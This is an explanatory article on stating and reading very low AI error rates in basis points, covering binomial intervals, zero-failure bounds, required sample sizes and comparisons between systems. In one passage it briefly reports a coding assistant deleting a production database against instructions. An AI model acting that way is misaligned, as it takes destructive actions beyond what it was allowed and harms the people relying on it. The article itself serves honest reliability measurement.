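# Reading AI error rates given in basis points: sample size, the definition of failure and what very low rates show

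## What a basis point is and what an error rate claims

A basis point (bp) is one hundredth of one percent, or 1 part in 10,000. Bankers use the unit for interest rates and fees, and it suits any quantity well below one percent. Some AI systems now have error rates in that range. A system with an error rate of 5 bp fails, on average, 5 times in 10,000 attempts, or once in 2,000.

Rates this low matter for two reasons. First, some tasks have become easy for strong models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro had perfect scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 99.8%. Second, some developers need failures to be rare because their system handles millions of requests or because a single failure can do a lot of damage. Accuracy in whole percentages is too coarse for either case. When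 Kim and colleagues ran small models on variants of school arithmetic problems, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all scored above 99.9%.

The table gives the same rates in several notations. Engineers use "nines" to mean the number of nines at the start of the success rate.

| Basis points | Percent | 1 in N | Failures per million | Success rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
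| 100 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99% | two |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | three |
| 5 | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 99.95% | between three and four |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99.99% | four |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.999% | five |

Each extra nine divides the number of failures by ten, so going from 99.9% to 99.999% divides it by 100. Kim and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude difference, but their own example of 1,000 failures against 10 is a difference of two orders of magnitude. Failures per million is probably the safest column for anyone who knows roughly how many requests a system will get. Kim and colleagues also use this measure on their project page, where a 99.9% score becomes 1,000 failures in a million queries.

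Some industries work to error rates far below the bottom row of the table. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or 0.00001 bp per flight hour. Each flight hour counts as one opportunity to fail, so the figure must be converted before it can be compared with an error rate per answer.

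### Absolute and relative change

Suppose a developer reduces an error rate from 10 bp to 5 bp. The rate has halved, falling by 5 bp, or 0.05 percentage points. The success rate has risen from 99.90% to 99.95%, which looks like a small change. All of these descriptions are correct, but a developer who wants to impress will report the halving. At a million requests a day, the change means 500 failures a day instead of 1,000.

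"The error rate rose by 1 percent" can mean two things. If the rate started at 10 bp, a relative rise of 1 percent takes it to 10.1 bp, while a rise of one percentage point takes it to 110 bp. "Rose by 1 bp" can only mean a rise to 11 bp. This is partly why people who deal in interest rates like the unit.

Readers also need the starting rate to interpret a relative change. Halving a rate of 10 bp removes 500 failures per million, while halving a rate of 0.1 bp removes 5. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve study (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), reports that the fraudulent share of US noncash payments rose by more than two-thirds between 2012 and 2015, and gives both rates, 2.60 bp and 4.38 bp. The absolute rise was 1.78 bp, less than 0.02 percentage points.

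### A unit borrowed from finance

The name "basis point" comes from trading in the "basis", the spread between two interest rates, which is usually too small to express conveniently in whole percentages. Among financial rates, the payment fraud rate is most like an AI error rate, because someone has to decide whether each payment was fraudulent. Gerdes and colleagues give a fraud rate of 4.38 bp for 2015, which is an estimated 61.7 million fraudulent payments divided by 141.0 billion total payments.

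Many fraud rates in basis points divide dollars by dollars instead. In *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2026), Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed reports that fraud on debit cards used in person in 2023 was 14.2 bp of transaction value on one type of card network and 5.1 bp on the other. ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a notice from a trade body for community banks, explains the 17.6 bp of debit card fraud losses in 2023 as $17.63 per $10,000 spent. The choice of denominator (what one divides by) can change the figure a great deal. The 4.38 bp figure for 2015 becomes 0.46 bp when measured by value.

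The basis point is a borrowed unit in AI evaluation, where developers and researchers normally report percentages. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a 0.05% refusal rate on production traffic (5 bp). Kim and colleagues report 0.0254% and 0.0614% for two models on one problem template, or about 2.5 and 6.1 bp. There is little reason to convert larger rates. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) gives counts such as 49 in 450 next to the percentage, 10.89%, and converting that to 1,089 bp would not help readers.

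Basis points are useful when error rates are so low that the zeros cause mistakes. A hurried reader can take 0.05% for 0.5%, or see a bare 0.05 in a table and not know whether it is a percentage or a proportion, which would make it 5%. Writing "5 bp" avoids both problems. It adds no precision, though, and may make the result look more precise than the test supports.

### From a count to a rate

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests an AI assistant and reports "2 failures in 4,000 trials, or 5 basis points". The conversion is correct, since 2 divided by 4,000 is 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. But stating the rate this way can lead readers to picture five failures in 10,000 trials, when the developer saw only two in 4,000. The Federal Reserve's figure of 4.38 bp is almost the same size but is based on tens of millions of fraudulent payments.

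A trial is one counted opportunity to fail, such as an answer, a task, a conversation or a run. If the developer put 400 questions to the assistant ten times each, that makes 4,000 trials. The tester decides what counts as one trial. In some of the tests by Kim and colleagues, a model answered the same problem 16 times and the majority answer counted as one trial, with a tie counted as a failure. Counting each answer as a trial would give a different error rate for the same model on the same problems.

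A failure is a trial whose outcome meets the stated definition of an error. If the definition is "the final number is wrong", answering 12 when the right answer is 24 counts as a failure, but explaining a correct answer clumsily does not.

The observed rate is the number of recorded failures divided by the number of trials, here 5 bp. With 4,000 trials, one failure gives a rate of 2.5 bp, two give 5 bp and three give 7.5 bp, with no values possible in between.

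The true rate is the long-run share of trials that would fail under the same conditions, and it can't be observed directly. If it were 8 bp, 4,000 trials would produce 3.2 failures on average, and a test with only 2 would be ordinary.

What connects the two rates is the binomial model, which treats each trial as a coin toss with the same small probability *p* of failure, unaffected by the other tosses. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* trials is then

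P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials fail. Suppose the assistant's true rate really is 5 bp, and the developer repeats the whole test many times with fresh trials. The model gives these results:

| Failures in 4,000 trials | Observed rate | Share of repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bp | 13.5% |
| 1 | 2.5 bp | 27.1% |
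| 2 | 5 bp | 27.1% |
| 3 | 7.5 bp | 18.0% |
| 4 | 10 bp | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | 12.5 bp or more | 5.3% |

So the test gives the correct figure a little more than a quarter of the time. About one time in seven, the developer would see no failures and might well announce that. The usual measure of this scatter is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 3.5 bp for a rate of 5 bp.

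### The 95% interval

Because of this scatter, careful reports include a range with the rate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true rate in at least about 95% of repeated experiments. For 2 failures in 4,000 trials, the standard exact procedure gives roughly 0.6 to 18 bp. Researchers can also put an interval on the difference between two rates. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* reports that one kind of failure fell from 5 in 300 to 0 in 300 when DeepSeek models could produce longer outputs. The difference was 1.67 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 3.67.

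If the assistant's true rate is 8 bp and a hundred teams each run 4,000 trials, each team will calculate an interval from its own count of failures. On average, at least 95 of the hundred intervals will contain 8 bp (about 98 with the exact procedure, which gives wider intervals than necessary when failures are few). The other teams will publish intervals that don't contain the true rate, and they will have no way of knowing. Researchers can check how often a method's intervals contain the true rate by repeating the estimates. Kim and colleagues did this with different random seeds and, in their main comparison, plotted only the methods whose 99% intervals contained the failure rate in close to 99% of the repeats.

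The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a range that contains the true rate over many experiments. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between 0.6 and 18 bp, because the true rate is a fixed number that this particular range either contains or misses. Calculating a probability for the true rate also requires a prior, which states how plausible the various rates were before the test. Ranges calculated with and without a prior are often close in practice, which is probably why people confuse them so often.

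The interval is also not a forecast of the next test's result. If the true rate is 5 bp, 13.5% of repeat tests will show no failures, as in the table above. Their observed rate of zero is outside the interval of 0.6 to 18 bp, so these tests alone exceed the 5% that a reader might expect to fall outside it.

The width of the interval reflects only random variation from sampling. If the test questions were easier than real ones, or if the grader missed some failures, the interval would be just as narrow but too low.

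### What "5 bp" takes for granted

To get from "2 failures in 4,000 trials" to "this assistant fails about 5 times in 10,000", a reader has to accept four assumptions, even before worrying about the interval:

1. The trials are independent.
2. Everyone agrees on what a failure is.
3. Every label is right.
4. The test inputs are like those the assistant meets in use.

Trials are independent if the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. That is doubtful if the 4,000 trials are 400 questions asked ten times each. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents report on tasks after a tool fails, deals with this by resampling answers in groups, one for each of its 100 tasks, so that several answers to one task are not treated as separate evidence. Failures can cluster strongly. On one problem template, Kim and colleagues traced about 82% of the failures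 of a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to problems that contained the fraction 2/7. If the invented developer's two failures both came from one awkward question, they look more like one piece of evidence than two.

It is hard to agree on what counts as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues object that in an average success rate, a harmless formatting error counts the same as the deletion of files, and they mention a case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. Two formatting errors in 4,000 tasks would give the same 5 bp as two deleted databases. It can also be unclear whether near misses should count. Gerdes and colleagues count only payments that cleared and settled, so their 4.38 bp excludes fraudulent attempts that the bank's system denied. An AI developer must likewise decide whether to count a harmful action that a filter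 stopped.

Perfect labelling means that the judge (the person, program or model that marks each trial as a failure or not) never makes a mistake. With only two failures, a single wrong label moves the rate by 2.5 bp, half of the reported figure. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, rankings of AI agents and decisions about their deployment vary with the judge, the tasks sampled and their mix of difficulty. Banks have the same problem with fraud, where Gerdes and colleagues call an accurate verdict "difficult, subject to error, and often prohibitively costly to verify".

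NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark from what it calls generalized accuracy, and says the two may differ enough to need different calculations. The invented developer's 5 bp is a benchmark figure. It applies to customers only if their questions are similar to the testers' and come in about the same proportions. The 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a better guide to real use because it comes from production traffic, though next year's traffic could be different.

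## What a few thousand trials can show

Even if all four assumptions hold, chance limits how much a tester can learn from a test about a rate of a few basis points. The limit is easiest to calculate when the test produces no failures.

### No failures in n trials

Doctors had this problem long before AI developers did. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is probably low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. It recommended a formula for calculating an upper limit on the risk when no adverse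 events have occurred, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* trials pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

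Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. For the hospital, the bound is 3%. If the invented developer had seen no failures in 4,000 trials, it would be 7.5 bp. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 cases. The full equation gives 9.5% instead of 10% at 30 cases, and 29.9 bp instead of 30 at 1,000 trials, so the approximation is accurate enough here.

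The last column of the table gives the chance that a test will produce no failures if the true rate is 5 bp.

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper bound | Failures per million at that bound | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 5 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 bp | 3,000 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 10 bp | 1,000 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 6 bp | 600 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 3 bp | 300 | 0.7% |
| 30,000 | 1 bp | 100 | about 1 in 3 million |

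A system that fails 5 times in 10,000 has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures in 4,000 trials. With 1,000 trials the chance is about 61%, so if ten developers each tested such a system that many times, about six could truthfully report that they had found no failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if an event is improbable enough, sampling from the model directly will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. It adds that language models now handle so many requests that events nobody saw in development are likely to occur in use.

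The rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side, because with no failures only the upper end is in doubt. A standard two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for each end, and replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the equation gives an upper bound of about 3.7/*n*, or 9.2 bp for 4,000 trials. Both bounds are legitimate, but a report should say whether it uses the one-sided or two-sided version.

### Two failures in 4,000

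The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. For the developer's 2 failures in 4,000 it works like this:

- The upper end is the true rate at which 2 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. At 18 bp, 4,000 trials produce 7.2 failures on average. The chance of seeing none is about 0.07%, of one 0.5% and of two 1.9%, which adds up to 2.5%.
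- The lower end is the true rate at which 2 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. That happens at 0.6 bp, where 4,000 trials produce an average of 0.24 failures.

The interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 18 bp. The assistant might fail once in 16,000 trials or once in 550, and the test can't distinguish between these rates with much confidence.

| Failures in 4,000 | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
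|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bp | 0 to 9.2 bp | no limit |
| 1 | 2.5 bp | 0.06 to 14 bp | 220 |
| 2 | 5 bp | 0.6 to 18 bp | 30 |
| 3 | 7.5 bp | 1.5 to 22 bp | 14 |
| 5 | 12.5 bp | 4.1 to 29 bp | 7 |
| 10 | 25 bp | 12 to 46 bp | 4 |

Every row has the same number of trials, but the relative uncertainty falls steeply as the number of failures rises. Extra trials improve the relative precision of a rate only when they produce extra failures. With 2 failures in 40,000 trials, the interval runs from 0.06 to 1.8 bp. Both ends are ten times lower than for 2 failures in 4,000, but the upper end is still 30 times the lower. With 20 failures in 40,000, the observed rate is 5 bp, the same as for 2 in 4,000, and the interval narrows to between 3.1 and 7.7 bp, a factor of 2.5.

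The relative standard error of an estimated failure rate is its standard error divided by the estimate. For rare failures, it is close to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of failures, so it depends almost entirely on how many failures were seen rather than how many trials were run. It is about 71% for two failures, 32% for ten and 10% for a hundred. "We ran 4,000 trials" therefore sounds more reassuring than it should, because most of those trials only confirm that failures are rare.

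It is easy to misjudge what the first failure after a long clean run shows. *First time seeing a rare event*, a short statistics essay, describes someone who inspects thousands of dogs before finding one with two tails. The estimated rate jumps from zero to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of dogs inspected, which is an infinite relative increase. The range of plausible rates changes much less, from 0 to 3/*n* before the discovery to about 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n* after it. (The second range comes from a Bayesian method explained below.) For 4,000 trials, the range moves from 0–7.5 bp to roughly 0.3–12 bp, so a developer who was confident before the first failure and alarmed after it probably misjudged the error rate at least once.

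### Why the textbook formula fails

Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the developer's test this gives 5 ± 6.9 bp, or −1.9 to 11.9 bp. The lower end is impossible because an error rate can't be negative. Cutting the interval off at zero would still leave the upper end too low, at 12 bp instead of 18, and people need the upper end to judge how bad a system could be.

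The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent trials follows a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. With two expected failures, the distribution is lopsided because the count can't go below zero but can reach five or six. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so if a test happens to produce few failures, both the estimate and the width of the interval are too small. With no failures, the interval is 0 ± 0. With one to three failures, its lower end is negative, however many trials the tester runs.

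*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, warns that the common approximations for confidence intervals can't be used when no adverse event occurs, and that researchers often give no interval then. Readers see a zero without a range, although this is when they need one most.

The bootstrap does not assume a bell curve, but it is also unreliable when failures are rare, because it can only reuse the results the test found. The analyst draws 4,000 results at random from the 4,000 actual results, with replacement, works out the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those rates is the interval. If the test found no failures, every resample also contains none, and the interval has zero width. With two failures, the bootstrap gives 0 to 12.5 bp. The upper end is nearly as low as that of the normal interval, and the lower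 end is zero, which the two observed failures rule out.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the normal interval contains the true rate, which statisticians call its coverage. With a true rate of 0.5% (50 bp), coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval from a test with exactly one failure just reaches the true rate at 591 trials but falls just short of it at 592, and about 15% of tests have exactly one failure. The same thing happens at lower rates with proportionally more trials. For a true rate of 5 bp, the drop comes at around 5,920 trials, well within the range that AI developers use.

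Textbooks attach warnings to the formula, for example that the expected number of failures should be at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this without knowing the true rate, and that the warning isn't strict enough. Even with very many trials, the worst-case coverage is no better than 87.5% with a minimum of 5 expected failures and 92.6% with a minimum of 10. If the true rate were 5 bp, the developer's 4,000 trials would have only two expected failures, which is below both minimums.

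AI researchers have had the same argument more recently. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracy and between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. In real results from a 20-question tool-use test, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

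Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but that does not justify using one for the developer's 4,000 trials. Their main simulations drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one draw in 500 would have had an error rate below 20 bp. At 5 bp, 4,000 trials produce two failures on average, the same as 100 questions at an error rate of 2%, so the developer's test is small for this purpose. Bowyer and colleagues also decline to name a number of questions above which the normal formula is safe, saying that it depends on context, and this caution fits the developer's case better than their headline figure does.

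### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but changes where the standard error comes from. For each candidate true rate, it takes the standard error that *that* rate would produce, and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for *k* failures in *n* trials gives

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 · √(*k*(1 − *k*/*n*) + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

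For 2 failures in 4,000 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is (3.92 ± 3.37)/4,003.84, or 1.4 to 18 bp. The constants added in the Wilson formula move the centre of the interval upwards and keep its width above zero when there are no failures. Dorman and colleagues use Wilson intervals when they estimate how often a small story-writing model produces unusual text by direct sampling.

A Bayesian interval combines a prior, in the form of a probability distribution, with the test results. This gives the posterior, and the central 95% of the posterior is the interval. For a failure rate the standard priors are beta distributions, which make the arithmetic easy. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), the posterior after *k* failures in *n* trials is

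Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½)

so the prior acts like half an extra failure and half an extra success. For 2 failures in 4,000 the interval is 1.0 to 16 bp.

| Method | 0 failures in 4,000 | 2 failures in 4,000 | 10 failures in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 bp | −1.9 to 12 bp | 10 to 40 bp |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 bp | 0 to 12.5 bp | 10 to 42.5 bp |
| Exact | 0 to 9.2 bp | 0.6 to 18 bp | 12 to 46 bp |
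| Wilson | 0 to 9.6 bp | 1.4 to 18 bp | 14 to 46 bp |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 6.3 bp | 1.0 to 16 bp | 13 to 44 bp |

All of these methods assume that the trials are independent and have the same failure probability. The exact method uses the binomial model without approximation, but its guarantee holds only if the developer fixed the number of trials in advance rather than stopping when the results looked good. Wilson's method assumes that a bell curve is close enough to the binomial distribution, and the Jeffreys interval needs a prior that the reader is willing to accept.

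The binomial model also gives the coverage of each method for a test of 4,000 trials. (The two-sided Jeffreys interval in these tables starts at zero when there are no failures, as Brown and colleagues recommend.)

| True rate | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bp | 33% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 bp | 55% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 bp | 86% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| 10 bp | 91% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

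At 1 bp the normal interval misses the true rate two times in three, mainly because 67% of tests have no failures and so produce an interval of zero width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that several better methods give shorter intervals than the normal one except when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Rates in basis points are all near 0, where a short normal interval reflects this zero-width problem and is no advantage.

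The Jeffreys interval can be too low when there are no failures. Its upper end is then 6.3 bp. If the true rate is just above that, about 8% of tests will still have no failures, and each of them will give an interval below the true rate, making the system look safer than it is. Brown and colleagues noticed the dip in coverage near zero and suggested replacing the upper end with the exact one, which is 9.2 bp in this example.

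Their general advice also needs care at these rates, because it chooses a method by the number of trials when the number of failures matters more. For more than 40 trials they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which is easy to teach and in effect adds two successes and two failures to the data before using the normal formula. But two extra failures are a large addition to a test that found none. For 0 failures in 4,000 trials, the method gives an interval of −2 to 12 bp, even though an error rate can't be negative.

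#### The choice of prior

The choice of prior matters a lot when a test finds no failures, but hardly at all when it finds many. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, which treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. For 4,000 trials with no failures, it gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 7.5 bp, the same as the rule of three, while the Jeffreys prior gives 4.8 bp. Both priors have a reputation for being neutral, but the uniform prior's bound is more than 50% higher.

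For this reason, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends replacing neutral priors with priors based on whatever is known. Suppose the developer's previous version failed 20 times in 40,000 trials and the new version differs only slightly. Combining a prior worth 20 failures in 40,000 trials with 4,000 new trials without a failure gives an average estimate of 20 in 44,000, or 4.5 bp, which is more believable than zero. The same paper warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead when people use them in later calculations. For example, a manager who multiplies the upper bound of 7.5 bp by a million daily requests and budgets for 750 failures a day is using a worst case as a forecast.

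The objection to such a prior is that it assumes much of what the test is meant to find out. If the new version has a fault that the old one lacked, 40,000 old trials will outweigh the evidence from 4,000 new ones. Bowyer and colleagues keep the uniform prior partly because reliable prior information is usually unavailable and choosing an informative prior can be arbitrary. A developer can reasonably publish both results, as long as the one without the old data comes first.

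### For and against exact intervals

Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative". The method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but because the number of failures can only be a whole number, actual coverage is usually higher and the interval is wider as a result. They think a 95% interval should contain the true rate about 95% of the time, sometimes slightly more and sometimes slightly less. They also argue that strict guarantees are rarely available in practice because most statistical models are only approximately true. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals, arguing that exact ones are too wide.

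Several statisticians disagreed in comments printed with the 2001 article. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that covering too often is less bad than covering too seldom, just as one would rather hire a fortune teller who beats the advertised accuracy than one who falls short of it. They added that other methods offer the same guarantee with shorter intervals. With 25 trials, the method they favoured gave shorter intervals on average than the Wilson method for true rates below 10%. Brown and colleagues replied that the guaranteed intervals could be 8% or 10% longer than theirs at other rates, a difference they did not consider negligible.

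The case for the exact interval seems stronger for error rates in basis points than it does in general. The exact interval is wider than Wilson's mostly at the lower end. For the developer's test, it starts at 0.6 bp and Wilson's starts at 1.4 bp, but both end at 18 bp. For a test with no failures, the exact upper bound is slightly lower than Wilson's. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough therefore loses almost nothing by choosing the exact interval for its guaranteed coverage. A researcher who wants the best single summary of the plausible rates, and who cares equally about both ends, has more reason to choose Wilson or Jeffreys. All three are much better than the normal formula, and standard software calculates each in a line or two of code.

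### How many digits the rate can bear

The developer's "5 basis points" has one significant digit, and even that is doubtful, since one failure more or less would change the rate by half. Writing "5.0 bp" or "0.0500%" would imply more precision than the test can have. Three failures would give exactly 7.5 bp, but the decimal comes from the division and doesn't reflect how well the test measured the rate, so it is better to write "about 8 bp" with the count beside it.

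Establishing a second digit takes far more failures. With 100 failures in 4,000 trials, the observed rate is 250 bp, but the exact interval is still roughly 200 to 300 bp, so the "2" is fairly safe and the "5" is a guess.

Success rates disguise this uncertainty. The three nines in "99.95% reliable" show only that failures are rare, so the figure looks more precise than it is. The exact 95% interval for the developer's test runs from 99.82% to 99.99%. Because the lower end is below 99.9%, the test does not establish 99.9% reliability at the 95% level, even though the headline figure is comfortably above it. A test of 4,000 trials with no failures would have narrowly established it, with an upper bound on the failure rate of 7.5 bp (or 9.2 bp two-sided) against a limit of 10 bp.

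Interval ends need rounding as well. The upper end for 2 failures is 16 or 18 bp depending on the method, so a decimal place would be meaningless. Upper bounds should be rounded up, since reporting a bound of 7.5 bp as "below 7 bp" overstates the evidence. For the invented test, a suitable report would be "2 failures in 4,000 trials, about 5 bp (exact 95% interval 0.6 to 18 bp)". The count matters most because readers can use it to recalculate everything else.

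## How many trials a claim or a comparison needs

An interval of 0.6 to 18 bp is too wide for most purposes, so the hypothetical developer will probably want more trials. How many more depends on whether the goal is to measure the rate, show that it is below a limit, or show that one system fails less often than another.

### Measuring a rate

The relative standard error of a low rate is about 1/√*k* for *k* failures, and *n* trials produce *np* failures on average. To reach a relative standard error of *r*, a tester therefore needs

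*n* ≈ 1/(*p* · *r*²)

Measuring a rate of 5 bp with a relative standard error of 10% takes 1/(0.0005 × 0.1²), or 200,000 trials. They would produce about 100 failures, and the exact 95% interval would run from 4.1 to 6.1 bp. A relative standard error of 30% would take only about 22,000 trials. Kim and colleagues use an equivalent formula to show that measuring a rate of 0.1 bp with a relative standard error of 10% takes 10 million trials.

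The formula contains *p*, the rate the tester wants to measure. The developer could use the ends of the interval from the first test, but 18 bp gives 56,000 trials and 0.6 bp gives 1.7 million. It is easier to decide in advance to continue until the hundredth failure, however many trials that takes. The relative standard error will then be about 10% whatever the true rate is.

### Showing that a rate is below a limit

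A developer who only wants to claim "below 1 bp" doesn't need to measure the rate so precisely. The tester chooses how many failures to allow, *c*, and then finds the number of trials at which a system with a true rate of exactly 1 bp would have only a 5% chance of producing *c* failures or fewer. With *c* = 0 this is the rule of three, which gives 30,000 trials. Allowing failures makes the test longer:

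| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5 bp | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 194,500 | 82% | over 99.9% |

For a limit of 10 bp, the required numbers of trials are all ten times smaller. The developer's 2 failures in 4,000 trials support a claim of "below 16 bp" but not "below 10 bp", which would take 6,300 trials with two failures.

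The shortest test needs the fewest trials but often rejects good systems. A system with a true rate of 0.5 bp, half the allowed rate, fails the 30,000-trial test almost four times in five. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. In an example in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), a statistician fixes both risks before designing the test. AI developers who quote only the 95% have fixed the consumer's risk but not the producer's. The danger is that a developer whose good system fails the short test will be tempted to run it again.

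### Comparing two systems

Comparisons are more expensive because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a developer hopes that a new version has reduced the error rate from 10 bp to 5 bp. The usual formula for the number of trials per system is

*n* ≈ 7.85 · (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real). The result is about 47,000 trials for each system. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9 bp would take about 1.5 million trials each, because the formula for *n* divides by the square of the difference.

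Kim and colleagues measured two models at 2.5 and 6.1 bp. With ordinary random sampling, this would have taken about 53,000 problems per model, or about 840,000 answers at 16 answers per problem. They avoided most of this work by using importance sampling, which concentrates on failure-prone inputs.

Many published comparisons use far fewer trials. Suppose system A fails 2 times in 5,000 and system B fails 6 times in 5,000. B's observed rate of 12 bp is three times A's 4 bp, but this is weak evidence that A is more reliable. If the two systems had the same true rate, each of the eight failures would be equally likely to come from either one. Eight fair coin tosses split 2–6 or more unevenly, in either direction, 74 times in 256, so the exact two-sided p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates are equal) is about 0.29. Even a 1–7 split would give 0.07.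 The exact 95% interval for B's rate divided by A's runs from about 0.5 to 30, so B could be the better system. With 20 and 60 failures in 50,000 trials each, the ratio would still be three, but the p-value would be below 0.00001.

This coin-toss calculation is nearly identical to Fisher's exact test, the standard test for two small counts. Minitab's guide *2-Sample % Defective Test* explains that the statistics program uses Fisher's test for the p-value but the normal approximation for the interval around the difference, so the two can disagree. For 0 failures against 5 in 5,000 trials each, the p-value is 0.06, but the interval runs from 1 to 19 bp, which excludes zero. The program automatically checks whether the interval is valid, and at these rates users should take its warning seriously.

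#### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two systems' 95% intervals overlap is a common but poor way to compare them. Suppose one system fails 25 times in 50,000 trials and another fails 45 times in 50,000. The exact intervals are 3.2 to 7.4 bp and 6.6 to 12 bp, which overlap, yet the p-value for the difference is about 0.02.

Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant at the 5% level, because the errors in independent estimates partly cancel. If both estimates have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times as large, not twice as large. The difference is significant once it exceeds 2.8 standard errors of a single estimate, but the intervals overlap until it exceeds 3.9. Requiring a gap between them amounts to using a significance level of about 0.6%. A gap is therefore good evidence of a difference,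 but an overlap is weak evidence either way, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

#### Using the same inputs

Running both systems on the same inputs can reduce the number of trials, because inputs on which both fail contribute nothing to the difference. In the formula, *p*₁ + *p*₂ becomes *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁₂, where *p*₁₂ is the share of inputs on which both systems fail. If the new version fails only on inputs where the old one also failed, detecting the fall from 10 to 5 bp takes about 16,000 inputs instead of 47,000. If the two systems have no failures in common, the number stays the same. Successive versions of one model probably share many failures, but models from different developers may share few.

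Testing both models on the same inputs can also reduce labelling. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared checkpoints, the saved versions of a model during training. When two checkpoints give the same response to a prompt, their scores cancel, so nobody has to score the response to find the difference. The study used a sampling method that made updated versions agree with the original as often as possible. After caching had removed duplicates, skipping the matching responses removed 56% of the remaining scoring work for one small model and 90% for another. The saving disappears if the report must also state the original model's own score, because its responses then need scoring.

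### How selection lowers the reported rate

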